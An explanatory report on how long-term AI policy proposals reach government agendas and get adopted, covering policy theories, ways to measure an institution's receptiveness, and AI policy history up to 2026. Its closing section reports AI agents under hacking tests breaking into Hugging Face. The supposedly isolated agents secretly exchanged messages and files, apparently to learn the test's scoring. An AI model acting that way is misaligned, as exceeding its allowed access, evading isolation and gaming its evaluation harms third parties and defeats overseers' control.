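# Where long-term AI policy proposals gain traction in governments and international bodies

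## What makes an AI policy proposal long-term, and why do institutions neglect such proposals?

An AI policy proposal is long-term if its supporters justify it mainly by effects they expect after the current electoral term, or by AI systems that do not yet exist. One example is a proposal to give government the power to halt an AI system that designs its own successors. A rule against biased hiring software does not qualify, because employers already use the software and the people it harms can complain about it now. Many proposals have both short-term and long-term justifications. A duty to report AI accidents, for example, helps today's users and also prepares an agency for worse accidents later. It counts as long-term only if its supporters justify it mainly by the need to prepare for those later accidents.

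Until recently, such proposals appeared mostly in academic papers. In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk (2019) listed ideas ranging from a complete moratorium on human-level AI research to an international treaty, and found few studies of how a government would come to adopt any of them. Winter and Bullock noted in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that by April 2026, California and New York had passed laws requiring developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to publish their policies for handling catastrophic risks. The European Union had a code of practice with similar duties, but the US Congress had passed nothing comparable.

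### What the proposals ask for

Perry and Uuk borrow political scientist Theodore Lowi's idea that the type of a policy shapes the political conflict over it. In their example, a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI would divide a whole country into winners and losers, while AI safety standards would mostly involve regulators, experts and firms. The conflict over long-term AI proposals likewise depends on what they would require a government to do.

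Some proposals would require companies to disclose information. A transparency duty makes them publish facts about their models, while a reporting duty makes them send facts, including reports of serious incidents, to a government office that can keep trade secrets confidential. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule for the most advanced models. Winter and Bullock put the burden at one email every few months from each of about five companies, and add that the companies did not object to the basic idea. This light burden won over the industry, but the government still abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

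Other proposals would build capacity, meaning the staff, money and skills a government will need later. The usual example is a public institute that tests AI models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has roughly a tenth of the British funding. Taxpayers fund these institutes, and developers lose almost nothing. The argument for starting early is that recruiting experts and building secure channels for sensitive data takes years.

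Conditional powers take effect only after a specified trigger. For example, a government could gain the authority to halt a model once tests show that it can help someone build a biological weapon. Such powers impose little burden when enacted, but they require trust in whoever will hold them. Winter and Bullock endorse if-then rules in general but left a wide expansion of emergency powers out of their recommendations. They point to the dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which, on their reading, the government used powers meant for wartime emergencies and foreign adversaries against a domestic company over a contract negotiation.

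Prohibitions are the most demanding proposals. A ban on developing superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in most intellectual fields, would end a project in which some of the world's richest companies have invested heavily. Winter and Bullock give a treaty against frontier AI development "no realistic chance" of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. They also think such a treaty would be bad policy, so their forecast deserves somewhat less weight. It is harder to dispute that a ban is less likely to be adopted than a reporting duty.

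### The horizon moves

Whether a proposal is long-term depends on when it is made. In late 2019 and 2020, for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people working on AI or biotechnology governance, including civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. They asked about dangers over the next 50 to 100 years. Six years later, Winter and Bullock start from a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years, meaning a change at least as large as the industrial revolution. Neither figure is a measurement, since the first comes from an interview question and the second is an assumption that Winter and Bullock decline to defend. But a 50-year horizon spans a dozen US presidential terms, compared with two or three for a ten-year horizon.

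Voters appear to notice a difference of this size. In *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism*, a review of empirical studies, Ogami (2024) describes a Finnish experiment in which people accepted policies whose benefits would arrive in five to ten years, but support fell significantly when the wait grew to 20 or 30. The experiment did not concern AI. If the pattern carries over, policies to address a danger will gain public support when the danger is expected in five to ten years instead of 20 or 30, even if people are no more patient than before.

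In 2023, for example, a rule about AI systems that find serious software flaws in bulk would have addressed a technology that did not yet exist. By April 2026, Winter and Bullock could cite reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers. A legislature that passes the same rule now is responding to an existing product. Institutions can therefore pass a run of new AI laws simply because a danger is closer, so such a run is weak evidence that any of them has learned to look further ahead. If technical progress stalls, proposals that seemed urgent can become long-term again.

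### Why institutions put such proposals off

Political scientists largely agree on the likely causes of institutions' neglect of long-term proposals. MacKenzie (2013), in *Future Publics*, names short electoral cycles, voters' immediate concerns, powerful actors with short-term interests, and the lack of political power of people who do not yet exist. In a chapter of *The Long View*, edited by Cargill and John (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill add gaps in knowledge, above all uncertainty about a policy's effects. Some of these explanations have stronger evidence than others.

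Electoral cycles are the most familiar explanation for this neglect. Politicians seeking re-election prefer benefits that voters can see before the next vote, and John and MacAskill put the usual horizon of elected officials at two to five years. Yet Ogami found mixed results on whether an approaching election makes politicians more short-sighted. Democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years, and a study of 125 countries found fewer new environmental rules in the year before a legislative election. But members of the US House of Representatives from both parties became more likely to vote for environmental measures as an election approached, and Canadian local politicians showed no effect when they chose infrastructure projects. Safety in office has somewhat better support as an explanation. A comparison of pension reforms in Canada, Germany, the UK and the US found that governments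 accepted costs now for benefits later when they had little fear of losing the next election. For AI proposals, this suggests considering how secure the sponsor is in office as well as when the next election is.

A second difficulty is that the costs come before the benefits. A government must decide how much to spend now and who pays. Ogami reports that Europeans support public investment in education, but less so when it means cutting pensions or unemployment benefits. Firms that expect to pay often lobby against a measure, but some support the cheapest version to prevent a more expensive one, as European power companies did with emissions trading. AI companies' mild response to the American reporting rule fits that pattern, but it is little guide to how they would respond to a ban.

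Uncertainty may matter more than impatience. In an American experiment on pension reform that Ogami describes, the policy's complexity and distrust of government put voters off more than the wait did. Distrust is especially damaging over long periods because the risk of reversal accumulates. If each newly elected government has an 80 percent chance of keeping an inherited policy, the policy has about a 51 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of surviving three elections, so even a perfectly patient voter should value the promised benefit at about half. Long-term investment is more common where parties share power, because a party that expects to keep a say has less reason to fear a reversal.

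Some of this hesitation is reasonable. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 US law on home audio recording that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Institutions that decline to legislate for technology that doesn't exist yet may be lazy, but they may also have learned from cases like these.

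Future people, finally, cannot vote, campaign or protest. In a British survey experiment that Ogami cites, most respondents still gave the welfare of future generations at least as much weight as their own, although a majority in a German one wanted government to put present needs first. Sympathy for future generations rarely produces an organised lobby, and Perry and Uuk expected AI risks to attract few organised groups because the problems seemed remote, costly and abstract. The shorter horizon changes this explanation more than the others. If the danger is ten years away, most of the people it threatens are already alive and many of them vote, so future people's absence from politics can no longer explain much of the neglect, though uncertainty and present costs still can.

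### What theories of policymaking predict

These causes explain why institutions normally neglect long-term proposals, but not why a neglected proposal sometimes passes. The best-known explanation for that comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described policymaking as three separate streams. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, define the problem stream as the issues that compete for policymakers' attention, the policy stream as the ideas and solutions that people inside and outside government develop, and the political stream as the political factors that influence attention, such as the national mood. A policy window is a short opportunity to join the three. In April 2026, for example, Mythos Preview supplied a problem and a bipartisan Senate bill to protect AI whistleblowers supplied a solution, but the bill still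 lacked the votes to pass.

Kingdon's framework predicts that long-term proposals succeed where someone has drafted the text before the problem becomes obvious, because attention moves on before anyone can write a law. Later scholars, whose work Signé (2026) reviews in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, added that a proposal does better when it is technically workable, affordable, consistent with prevailing values and free of organised opponents. A testing institute meets all of these conditions better than a ban does. These scholars also divided Kingdon's policy window into one that puts a proposal on the agenda and a second that decides whether it passes, with party numbers and vetoes mattering more in the second.

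The framework is easier to apply after the fact than in advance, because an analyst who knows that a law passed can nearly always find a policy window. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's work or its later restatements, but only 334 said in their abstracts that they applied the theory. They also repeat an earlier review's complaint that scholars use the same words with different meanings.

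Someone has to join the streams, and Kingdon calls the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They spend time, energy and money on getting a particular change adopted. In an example from Perry and Uuk, campaigners against autonomous weapons got little press when they called the weapons "armed quadcopters", and a great deal after they renamed them "slaughterbots" and released a short film. On this account, proposals should go furthest in institutions that policy entrepreneurs can access. Their influence need not favour the public interest. Signé cites research that describes large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", able to influence which problems get attention, which solutions circulate and which politicians listen.

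A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. Perry and Uuk's example is the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, which set off much discussion of AI's future, especially in China. Several of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees thought that governance of catastrophic risk was so reactive that better systems would have to wait for a disaster of some size. Signé reports the political scientist Thomas Birkland's finding that the effect of focusing events depends on whether the causes and harms are clear and whether organised groups are ready to use them. One accident could therefore produce a law in a country with an active AI safety lobby and only news coverage in a neighbouring one. Long-term proposals have a further disadvantage, since a catastrophe that has never happened cannot be a focusing event. Their advocates have to work with smaller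 accidents and near misses.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observed that most policy hardly changes for years. In their theory of punctuated equilibrium, an established group controls both how people understand an issue and who may decide it, until newcomers get in and policy changes abruptly. Such a change can also end a long-term policy, as happened to the American reporting rule after the change of president. The theory predicts that proposals will fail for a long time and then advance quickly, with better prospects where no established group yet controls the issue. It also explains why access to decisions is worth fighting over. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill provision that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Had the provision passed, people seeking a new AI rule would have had almost nowhere to go except Congress, which rarely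 legislates.

Baumgartner and Jones also described venue shopping, in which advocates take a proposal to the institution most likely to accept it. Supporters of transparency rules for frontier AI who found Congress unpromising could turn to the California and New York legislatures, where such laws passed. On this theory, long-term proposals should do best where few actors can block them and the decision-makers are already sympathetic. Venue shopping also makes institutions harder to compare, because advocates choose where to focus their effort. California's record may partly reflect its legislature and partly the number of people who decided to try there first.

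The theories differ on one point that evidence could settle. If windows matter most, the same institution should accept long-term proposals in some years and refuse them in others. If venues matter most, some institutions should stay ahead of others through good years and bad. The channels to compare, meaning the institutional routes by which a proposal reaches people who can adopt it, are these:

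- national parliaments and state legislatures
- heads of government and security agencies
- expert advisory commissions
- offices that governments have created to represent future generations
- standards bodies and the groups that draft codes of practice
- international organisations

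## What evidence would show that an institution is receptive?

An institution is receptive if a proposal goes further with it than it would have gone without it. Showing this requires a record of how far the proposal went and an argument about how far it would have gone anyway. For example, a researcher can look up whether a parliament passed a clause, but has to infer what would have happened to the clause if the parliament's technology committee had never existed.

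### The stages of take-up

The record is the easier part. It has five stages, each with a sign that an outsider can check.

| Stage of take-up | Observable sign | What the sign leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A committee holds a hearing on the proposal | Whether any member supports it |
| Endorsement | Ministers or legislators sign a statement in favour | Whether they would accept the costs |
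| Adoption | A legislature enacts the clause, or an agency issues a binding rule | Whether anyone will enforce it |
| Implementation | An office has staff and a budget for the task | Whether the work depends on its present sponsors |
| Survival | The next government keeps the law, the staff and the money | Whether it could withstand a determined opponent |

Later signs are usually stronger evidence because they require more from the institution. A hearing takes an afternoon, while a budget line takes money from something else. Proposals do not always move through the stages in order, though. A minister can fund a testing institute without a statute, and a legislature can enact a clause inside a larger bill without holding a hearing on it. The US government formally proposed a reporting rule for frontier models, but the next administration abandoned it, so the rule counts as endorsed but not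 adopted.

The early stages are also poor predictors of the later ones. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing computer forecasts of AI policy, checked its outcomes against records of 82,967 bills from the six US Congresses since 2015. Of the 558 bills that concerned AI, 14 became law, or about 2.5 percent. Some bills in the current Congress are still pending, and this count may miss provisions that Congress added to larger laws. Even so, someone who knows only that an AI bill has been introduced should expect it to fail.

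### Why adopted recommendations are a poor count

The number of recommendations a government adopts can greatly overstate an advisory body's influence. Advisory bodies often report this number, and admirers of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence cite its record this way. Suppose a commission publishes 100 recommendations and the government adopts 40, but ministries were already preparing 25 of the 40 when the commission began work. If those 25 would have gone ahead anyway, the commission can take credit for at most 15, and fewer if a lobby group or a foreign law brought about some of the 15.

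The most relevant evidence is counterfactual adoption, meaning adoption that would not have happened without the body in question. A raw count of adopted recommendations is easy to inflate, because a commission can ask ministries what they are planning and recommend it. A high adoption rate may therefore reflect the commission's caution. The count also gives a recommendation to publish a glossary the same weight as one to license frontier developers.

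This correction can go too far. Ministries often shelve drafts, and some of the 25 might have been shelved without the commission. To find out, an investigator would have to check whether each draft had funding, a date and a minister's support before the commission reported. That work is slow, which is probably one reason the raw count remains popular.

### Experiments and comparisons

Random assignment is the clearest way to learn what would have happened without a campaign. Suppose a campaign group picks 200 of 400 legislators at random, offers them a briefing on AI risk and leaves the other 200 alone. If 30 legislators in the first group later raise the subject in debate, compared with ten in the second, the briefing probably accounts for the difference, because random selection made the two groups alike on average. Researchers have run this kind of experiment on AI policy with US state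 legislators.

Randomised outreach experiments are best suited to measuring attention, because researchers can contact many legislators and record each one's response. They are less suited to studying laws, since each law is a single outcome for a whole legislature, or expert commissions, which researchers cannot randomly assign to governments. If legislators who attend a briefing pass on what they learned to those who do not, the experiment will understate the effect of outreach. One experiment also measures whether outreach works in only one place. To show that one legislature is more receptive than another, researchers would have to run the same experiment in both.

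Where no lottery is possible, the next best evidence comes from comparing similar campaigns. Advocates sometimes bring nearly the same draft to several parliaments in the same year. Different results may reflect differences between the parliaments, but they may equally reflect a scandal, a coalition agreement or a better local organiser. Comparing campaigns within one institution removes some of these differences. For example, the number of British parliamentarians who back ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI, would be more informative if compared with the number who backed a similar campaign on another subject. The comparison would still be of little help in judging whether Parliament is willing to legislate, since both campaigns may have stopped at signatures.

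### How close the outcome comes to what each group wanted

Political scientists who study lobbying have more methods to draw on, because they have struggled with the same missing comparison for decades. *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* (Vannoni, 2026) reports that the field has recently converged on preference attainment, which measures how close an outcome is to what each group asked for.

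*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews one version of the method. The political scientists Schneider and Baltz followed 15 European Commission proposals in four countries. They measured how far the lead ministry's first position was from a group's ideal outcome, then subtracted how far the final national position was from that ideal. Suppose an AI safety group wants companies to report serious incidents within two days, the ministry opens with 30 days, and the government settles on 15. The distance shrinks from 28 days to 13, so the group gains 15 days.

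This method can detect influence that leaves no trace, such as that of a private meeting or a government's fear that a company will invest elsewhere, and it works for many cases at once. But a group that asks for what the government already intended to do will appear very successful, which is the same problem as with the 25 recommendations. Stated positions can also be tactical. For example, a group may ask for a moratorium in the hope of getting a reporting duty.

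Assessments of success also depend on whether researchers consider the reversion point, meaning what happens if nobody reaches a decision, as *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) showed. For long-term AI proposals, the reversion point is usually no rule at all. A modest reporting law is a large gain over having no rule, even if it is small compared with the ban on superintelligence that some of its supporters wanted.

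In a related technique, paired comparison, researchers take every pair of actors and judge whose position lay closer to the final decision. With 20 actors that means 190 pairs, so researchers mostly use it on single cases. The technique understates the influence of actors with extreme demands. Dür describes a study of the 1992 climate convention in which the United States scored much lower than the European Union or Japan, and only slightly higher than the oil-exporting countries. He suspects that this bias explains the result. The same bias would affect campaigners for a ban on superintelligence. If they moved a government from no rule to a reporting duty, a company that had asked for a reporting duty from the start would score higher than they did.

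### Following a clause back to its source

To show how a group got its way, which distances cannot do, a researcher can compare the text of a proposal with the text of the law. A long run of identical words is hard to explain by chance, and dated drafts show which text came first. Software can make such comparisons quickly across thousands of bills. But legislative drafters reuse stock phrases, and two documents may match because both copied a third. Text tracing also misses cases where a government takes an idea and puts it in its own words, and it counts a law as a full success for a proposal even if the law keeps the proposal's definitions and drops its duties.

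In process tracing, the matching text is one piece of evidence among many. The researcher uses drafts, minutes, press reports and interviews to reconstruct the steps between a suspected cause and an outcome. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists and the Single European Act, the 1980s treaty that relaunched European integration. Cowles argued that the group helped bring about the Act, on the evidence that its members had access to the main decision-makers, its ideas appeared in their decisions, and the timing fitted.

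Process tracing lets a researcher test rival explanations of a particular case, but its evidence is often incomplete. If lobbying happened in private, a strict researcher may mistake a lack of sources for a lack of influence. Dür concludes that process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. He recommends combining them, although he admits that there is no rule for what to do when the two methods give different results.

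Researchers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a single clue should change their minds. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) sets out steps for applying the rule to case studies, treating each probability as a rational degree of belief in a claim given limited information. In an invented example, a law contains a clause that an expert commission had recommended, and a researcher wants to know whether the commission caused the clause to be included.

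Before looking at the evidence, the researcher puts the probability at 0.20. She then finds that the clause and the recommendation have nearly identical wording. She judges that she would find such a match with probability 0.6 if the commission caused the clause, and 0.1 if it did not. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by its starting belief and divides the first product by the sum of both:

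(0.20 × 0.6) / (0.20 × 0.6 + 0.80 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60

The match has tripled her confidence, and many investigators would stop there. But she goes on to the ministry's archive and discovers a draft, older than the commission's report, with the same clause. Given the matching wording, she would expect such a draft with probability 0.05 if the commission was the cause, and 0.5 if it was not. The 0.60 now serves as the starting belief:

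(0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.5) = 0.03 / 0.23 ≈ 0.13

Her confidence is now lower than before she found the match. The obvious reading is that the commission copied the ministry.

These numbers look more exact than they are. If commission members had been talking to the ministry before they published, an earlier draft would be less surprising, and a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.05 would leave her belief at about 0.38. A starting belief of 0.50 instead of 0.20 would have the same effect. Still, a critic can now see which judgement to dispute. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, repeats a colleague's defence of the method, that researchers were making such judgements anyway. In an appendix, Fairfield and Charman replace the original tests in an earlier study by Fairfield on taxing economic elites with explicit Bayesian analysis.

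Other scholars have doubted that the benefits justify the effort. One issue in the reply, *Understanding Bayesianism* (Charman, Fairfield and Bennett 2021), is whether the competing explanations exclude each other. In the invented case, "the commission caused the clause" and "the ministry wrote it first" can both be true, for example if the ministry shelved its draft until the commission gave it political cover. A careful researcher would treat that as a separate explanation with its own probability.

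### Friendly venues and flattering accounts

Venue shopping makes all of these methods less reliable, because advocates may take modest proposals to one institution and their boldest to another. If one state legislature passes five of ten AI safety bills and another passes one of ten, the first looks five times as receptive. But the two might have treated the same bill alike if advocates sent ten modest bills with willing sponsors to the first and whatever was left to the second. A fair comparison needs the same text in both places, or at least a list of the proposals that advocates chose not to bring.

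Some refusals leave no record. Dür points out that a sample of European Commission proposals excludes every initiative that lobbying stopped before the proposal stage. Similarly, a parliament whose leaders quietly discourage members from introducing long-term AI bills could still pass every one that is introduced. Elections can cause the opposite error. If voters elect legislators who already favour an AI safety law, a method that measures influence by changes in legislators' views will find none.

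Asking the people involved is quicker, and their answers can cover every route of influence. But they have reasons not to be fully truthful. An association may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down so that opponents do not organise. Decision-makers like to say that nobody influences them. Dür found that non-governmental organisations complained of their own weakness in European trade policy and of the power of business, while business lobbyists complained of the opposite. Outside experts may simply repeat the common belief that big companies win, whereas Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, argue that businesses are, overall, less successful than citizen groups in EU lawmaking. An AI safety group's annual report is therefore useful as a list of leads to check, but it is weak evidence that the group's meetings changed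 anything.

### Symbolic adoption and dilution

Adoption can be symbolic, meaning that a government accepts a proposal's name and purpose without the means to carry it out. For example, it might announce a duty to report AI incidents but set no penalty and create no office to read the reports. Amendments can also dilute a proposal more gradually by narrowing the definition of a covered model, lengthening a deadline or removing an audit.

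Automated scoring of documents will not reliably catch either problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores how strongly a policy emphasises aims such as safety or national security, but states that the tool does not assess effectiveness or desirability. A law can mention safety repeatedly without requiring anyone to do anything.

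A better check is to list the working parts of a proposal before negotiations start: who has to act, what triggers the duty, what they must do, who enforces it and what happens if they refuse. The researcher then marks which parts are still in the final text. Small changes deserve attention because, in AI law, a technical threshold can determine whether a statute covers every leading developer or none. In another of Dür's examples, a researcher concluded that an oil industry forum had little influence over EU rules on maritime transport because it had affected only technical questions. Yet the forum had prevented the compensation fund it opposed and had pushed decisions to the international level, as it wanted.

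### Simulated political feasibility

Language models seem to offer a substitute for the missing comparison, since a researcher can run the same simulated parliament with and without a disaster. Le and colleagues describe a pilot in which a model played politicians, voters, AI companies, security agencies and research labs, each with incentives the researchers had written, and estimated the probability that a government would adopt a measure. For a licence for training frontier models in 2028, the estimated probability was 0.08 in ordinary conditions and 0.82 after an attack on the electricity grid. For a duty to report large training runs, it rose from 0.18 to 0.82.

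Le and colleagues label these figures "not empirical predictions", and there are good reasons to agree. The researchers specified that AI safety is a minor concern for every player, so the low starting figures partly restate that assumption. After the attack, the model gave a burdensome licence and a light reporting duty the same chance, although burden matters in nearly every theory of policymaking. The pilot's ten estimates across five scenarios take only five different values, which seems to reflect how a language model picks numbers more than it reflects politics.

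The pilot did better on 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, with 77 percent correct overall and 66 percent on the hard cases. But a model's training data may have covered those decisions. Even the oldest model in the project, whose training data supposedly ended in September 2021, could recall four of six outcomes from 2023 or later. In another test, the system chose an expert panel's most popular policy in 14 of 15 cases, but the experts were also simulated by language models. The researchers have not run a study with human experts.

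The main benchmark uses real measures and is more informative. It scores predictions of passage by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on measures that passed and the accuracy on measures that failed, so guessing scores about 0.50. Forecasts based on a measure's content scored 0.80, and adding the events that led up to the measure raised this to 0.89. Forecasts based only on the jurisdiction scored 0.86, higher than those based on content.

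This is more likely to reflect how the collection was put together than large differences in how receptive institutions are. Much of the material from outside the United States comes from a database of national AI policies, which probably lists few that failed, while the American records include thousands of failed bills. Le and colleagues warn that jurisdiction distorts their passage results. They found only three failed measures recent enough that the outcome was not in their models' training data. A much fairer test will come from another 68 predictions, which can't be checked until the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

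Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, doubt that ordinary accuracy tests can ever settle whether a policy simulation is reliable, because nobody observes the outcomes of policies that a government did not choose. They also worry that once officials cite an imperfect output, it can enter the policy record and become the baseline for later models. A figure such as 0.08 for a frontier licence could do real damage this way if a minister's adviser took it as a reason not to try.

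### What would count against receptivity

A claim that an institution is receptive is worth little unless evidence could disprove it. The most direct evidence against it would be the same proposal advancing just as far, at about the same time, in comparable places that lack the institution. If five countries adopt incident reporting in one year and only two of them have a parliamentary AI committee, the committees probably did not matter much. Finding an older draft of the proposal in a ministry archive would also count against the claim, as would the institution closing without visibly affecting the proposals it used to promote.

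An institution that has long discussed proposals without acting on them is also less likely to be receptive. For example, a committee might hold hearings on advanced AI for five years without producing a bill, an amendment or a budget request. If proposals stop moving when one legislator retires, their progress depended on that legislator rather than on the institution's receptiveness.

A single defeat is much weaker evidence than a single success. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a receptive legislature passes 10 percent of the long-term AI bills it receives, and an unreceptive one passes 2.5 percent. One failure has a probability of 0.90 in the first and 0.975 in the second, so it barely helps distinguish them. If the bills are independent, it takes 20 failures in a row to cut the odds that the legislature is receptive to about a fifth of what they were, whereas one success multiplies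 those odds by four. Some successes also produce no new law. In 2025 the US Senate removed a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, and a researcher who counted only new statutes would have missed it.

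## When do long-term AI risks reach a government's agenda?

A government's agenda is the set of problems its officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. In Kingdon's account, officials come to see a condition as a problem through focusing events, indicators such as unemployment figures, and feedback from existing programmes. The political scientist Daniel Schiff has measured how this worked in US AI policy before ChatGPT, in one study of government documents and another of Twitter messages. The evidence for the years since 2023 is less systematic.

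### What federal strategy documents named, and what they proposed

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, read 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government had listed on its AI.gov website as key to its AI strategy. Most came from executive agencies. He marked each paragraph with the problems, solutions, events and issue frames it mentioned (a frame presents an issue by emphasising one side of it), coding more than 4,100 paragraphs from about 2,300 pages. He gave each document equal weight so that a long report on bias would not dominate the results. Schiff did all the coding himself, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed.

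He sorted the results by two approaches to technology policy. The traditional approach aims at economic growth and national strength and relies on experts. The approach he calls transformative aims at social goals and gives the public a say.

Nearly 96 percent of the focusing events in the documents were traditional ones, such as technical advances, military developments and computers' victories at chess and Go. Forty documents mentioned at least one such event, and only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. The documents hardly mentioned wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes, which had been in the news for years, or the warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

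Ethics still came up in 57 of the 63 documents, and innovation in 59. But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents and ethics in only 12, and many passages on ethics treated it as a means to something else. The Commerce Department, for example, worried that suspicions of bias might slow the adoption of AI. The problem the documents raised most often was the need to realise AI's benefits.

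Policies were even scarcer. Four kinds of solution made up 53 percent of all proposed solutions: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training. Twenty-eight documents mentioned inequality or inclusion, but so few called for a stronger social safety net or redistributive taxes that Schiff dropped those solutions from the analysis. The public was mentioned in 46 documents, but only 24 proposed any concrete way to engage it, while plans to involve experts often specified roles, institutions and even timelines.

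Schiff's comparison left out artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. It came up fewer than 63 times in those 2,300 pages, below the cut-off of one mention per document. A related problem, "value alignment", passed the cut-off, but it was one of five social and ethical problems that together drew about 16 percent of mentions.

Schiff's explanations for the missing policies are tentative. Some remedies may have gone beyond what American officials would accept, and others had no obvious technical form. In 2019, the government's standards agency reported broad agreement that AI standards should cover ethics, but no clarity on how to do it or whether the science was ready. Agencies also kept to familiar issues. The highway safety agency, for example, addressed the safety of self-driving cars but not inequality. An official who worried about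 advanced AI in 2019 probably faced all of these obstacles, with no test to require and no agency responsible for requiring one. Schiff did not cover hearings, speeches or private meetings, so the documents can't show whether members of Congress or lobbyists were raising the subject there.

### Do politicians follow the public?

If agencies overlook a risk, voters might still force it onto the agenda. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) examined this possibility by comparing 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to identify messages about innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, and counted them each week.

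Two rising series look related even when neither affects the other, so Schiff's main model, a regression with ARIMA errors, first accounts for the trend and momentum in Congress's own messages. It then estimates how much of the remaining variation is associated with public messages in the same week. The table gives the estimated effect of a surge in public messages, defined as a rise of one standard deviation. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if public messages had none.

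| Subject of messages | Congress's weekly average | Extra messages from Congress in a surge | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Congress influenced the public much less than the public influenced Congress. A surge in Congress's messages went with a rise of only 2.4 percent in the public's. A surge in *New York Times* coverage went with 13.1 percent more messages from Congress. Schiff also ran a vector autoregression, a model in which all three groups can affect one another after a delay of one or two weeks. The public again led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. The public's messages explained 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

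Schiff wanted to know whether the public has a special role in getting politicians to notice ethical concerns. These figures don't support that idea, but they also don't show that the public has less influence on ethics than on innovation. The p-values imply a standard error of nearly 0.2 messages a week for each of the two estimates, which is about the size of the difference between them. Congress averaged only two messages on ethics a week, so a real effect would be easy to miss.

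Congress's interest in ethics nevertheless grew quickly. Ethics went from almost none of members' AI messages to about half in three years, while its share of the public's AI messages rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8. Members probably got the subject from somewhere other than the public, such as the press, researchers or campaign groups. People who used the hashtag #AI were also not a cross-section of voters, as Schiff acknowledges, and a news event could have prompted both groups to post in the same week. Posting on Twitter is also one of the easiest ways for a politician to give a subject attention. Neither study tracks concern about advanced AI as a separate frame, so they apply to long-term risk only by analogy.

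### From ChatGPT to the Paris summit

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 was a focusing event that involved no disaster. Leicht (2024) writes in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that groups worried about frontier AI saw a policy window and worked hard to use it. In the next two years, the British government held an AI Safety Summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, several countries set up testing institutes, and the EU passed its AI Act.

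By December 2024 Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, had concluded that the political opening was too small for what advocates were trying to achieve. California's SB 1047 had failed and left behind an organised opposition. Biden's executive order on AI was in danger, and France seemed to be working against safety efforts. Britain was the exception, because the new Labour government was mostly keeping its Conservative predecessor's commitments.

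Government interest in long-term AI risks reached a low point around the Paris summit in early 2025. The summit belonged to the same series as the British one, but its hosts called it the AI Action Summit, and US Vice President JD Vance told attendees that he was not there to talk about AI safety. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone suggests several reasons for the shift, including changes of government, other urgent priorities and a stronger sense of international competition. None of these is evidence that the risks had shrunk. Leicht thinks advocates were also partly responsible. Their warnings about AI-designed pathogens led some decision-makers to expect the danger sooner than the evidence justified, and advocates lost credibility when later studies suggested that the current risk was limited.

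Leicht and Whittlestone both work in AI safety policy, the field they describe, and neither counts hearings, speeches or bills. The pattern is still hard to dispute, since the executive order is no longer in force and the summits changed their name and subject. But California and New York passed their frontier AI laws without that attention in Washington, after the Paris summit and before any of the incidents of summer 2026.

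### The agent incidents of 2026

Some attention had returned by the spring, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview proved able to find software flaws in bulk. Something closer to a classic focusing event followed that summer. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

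METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring worked.

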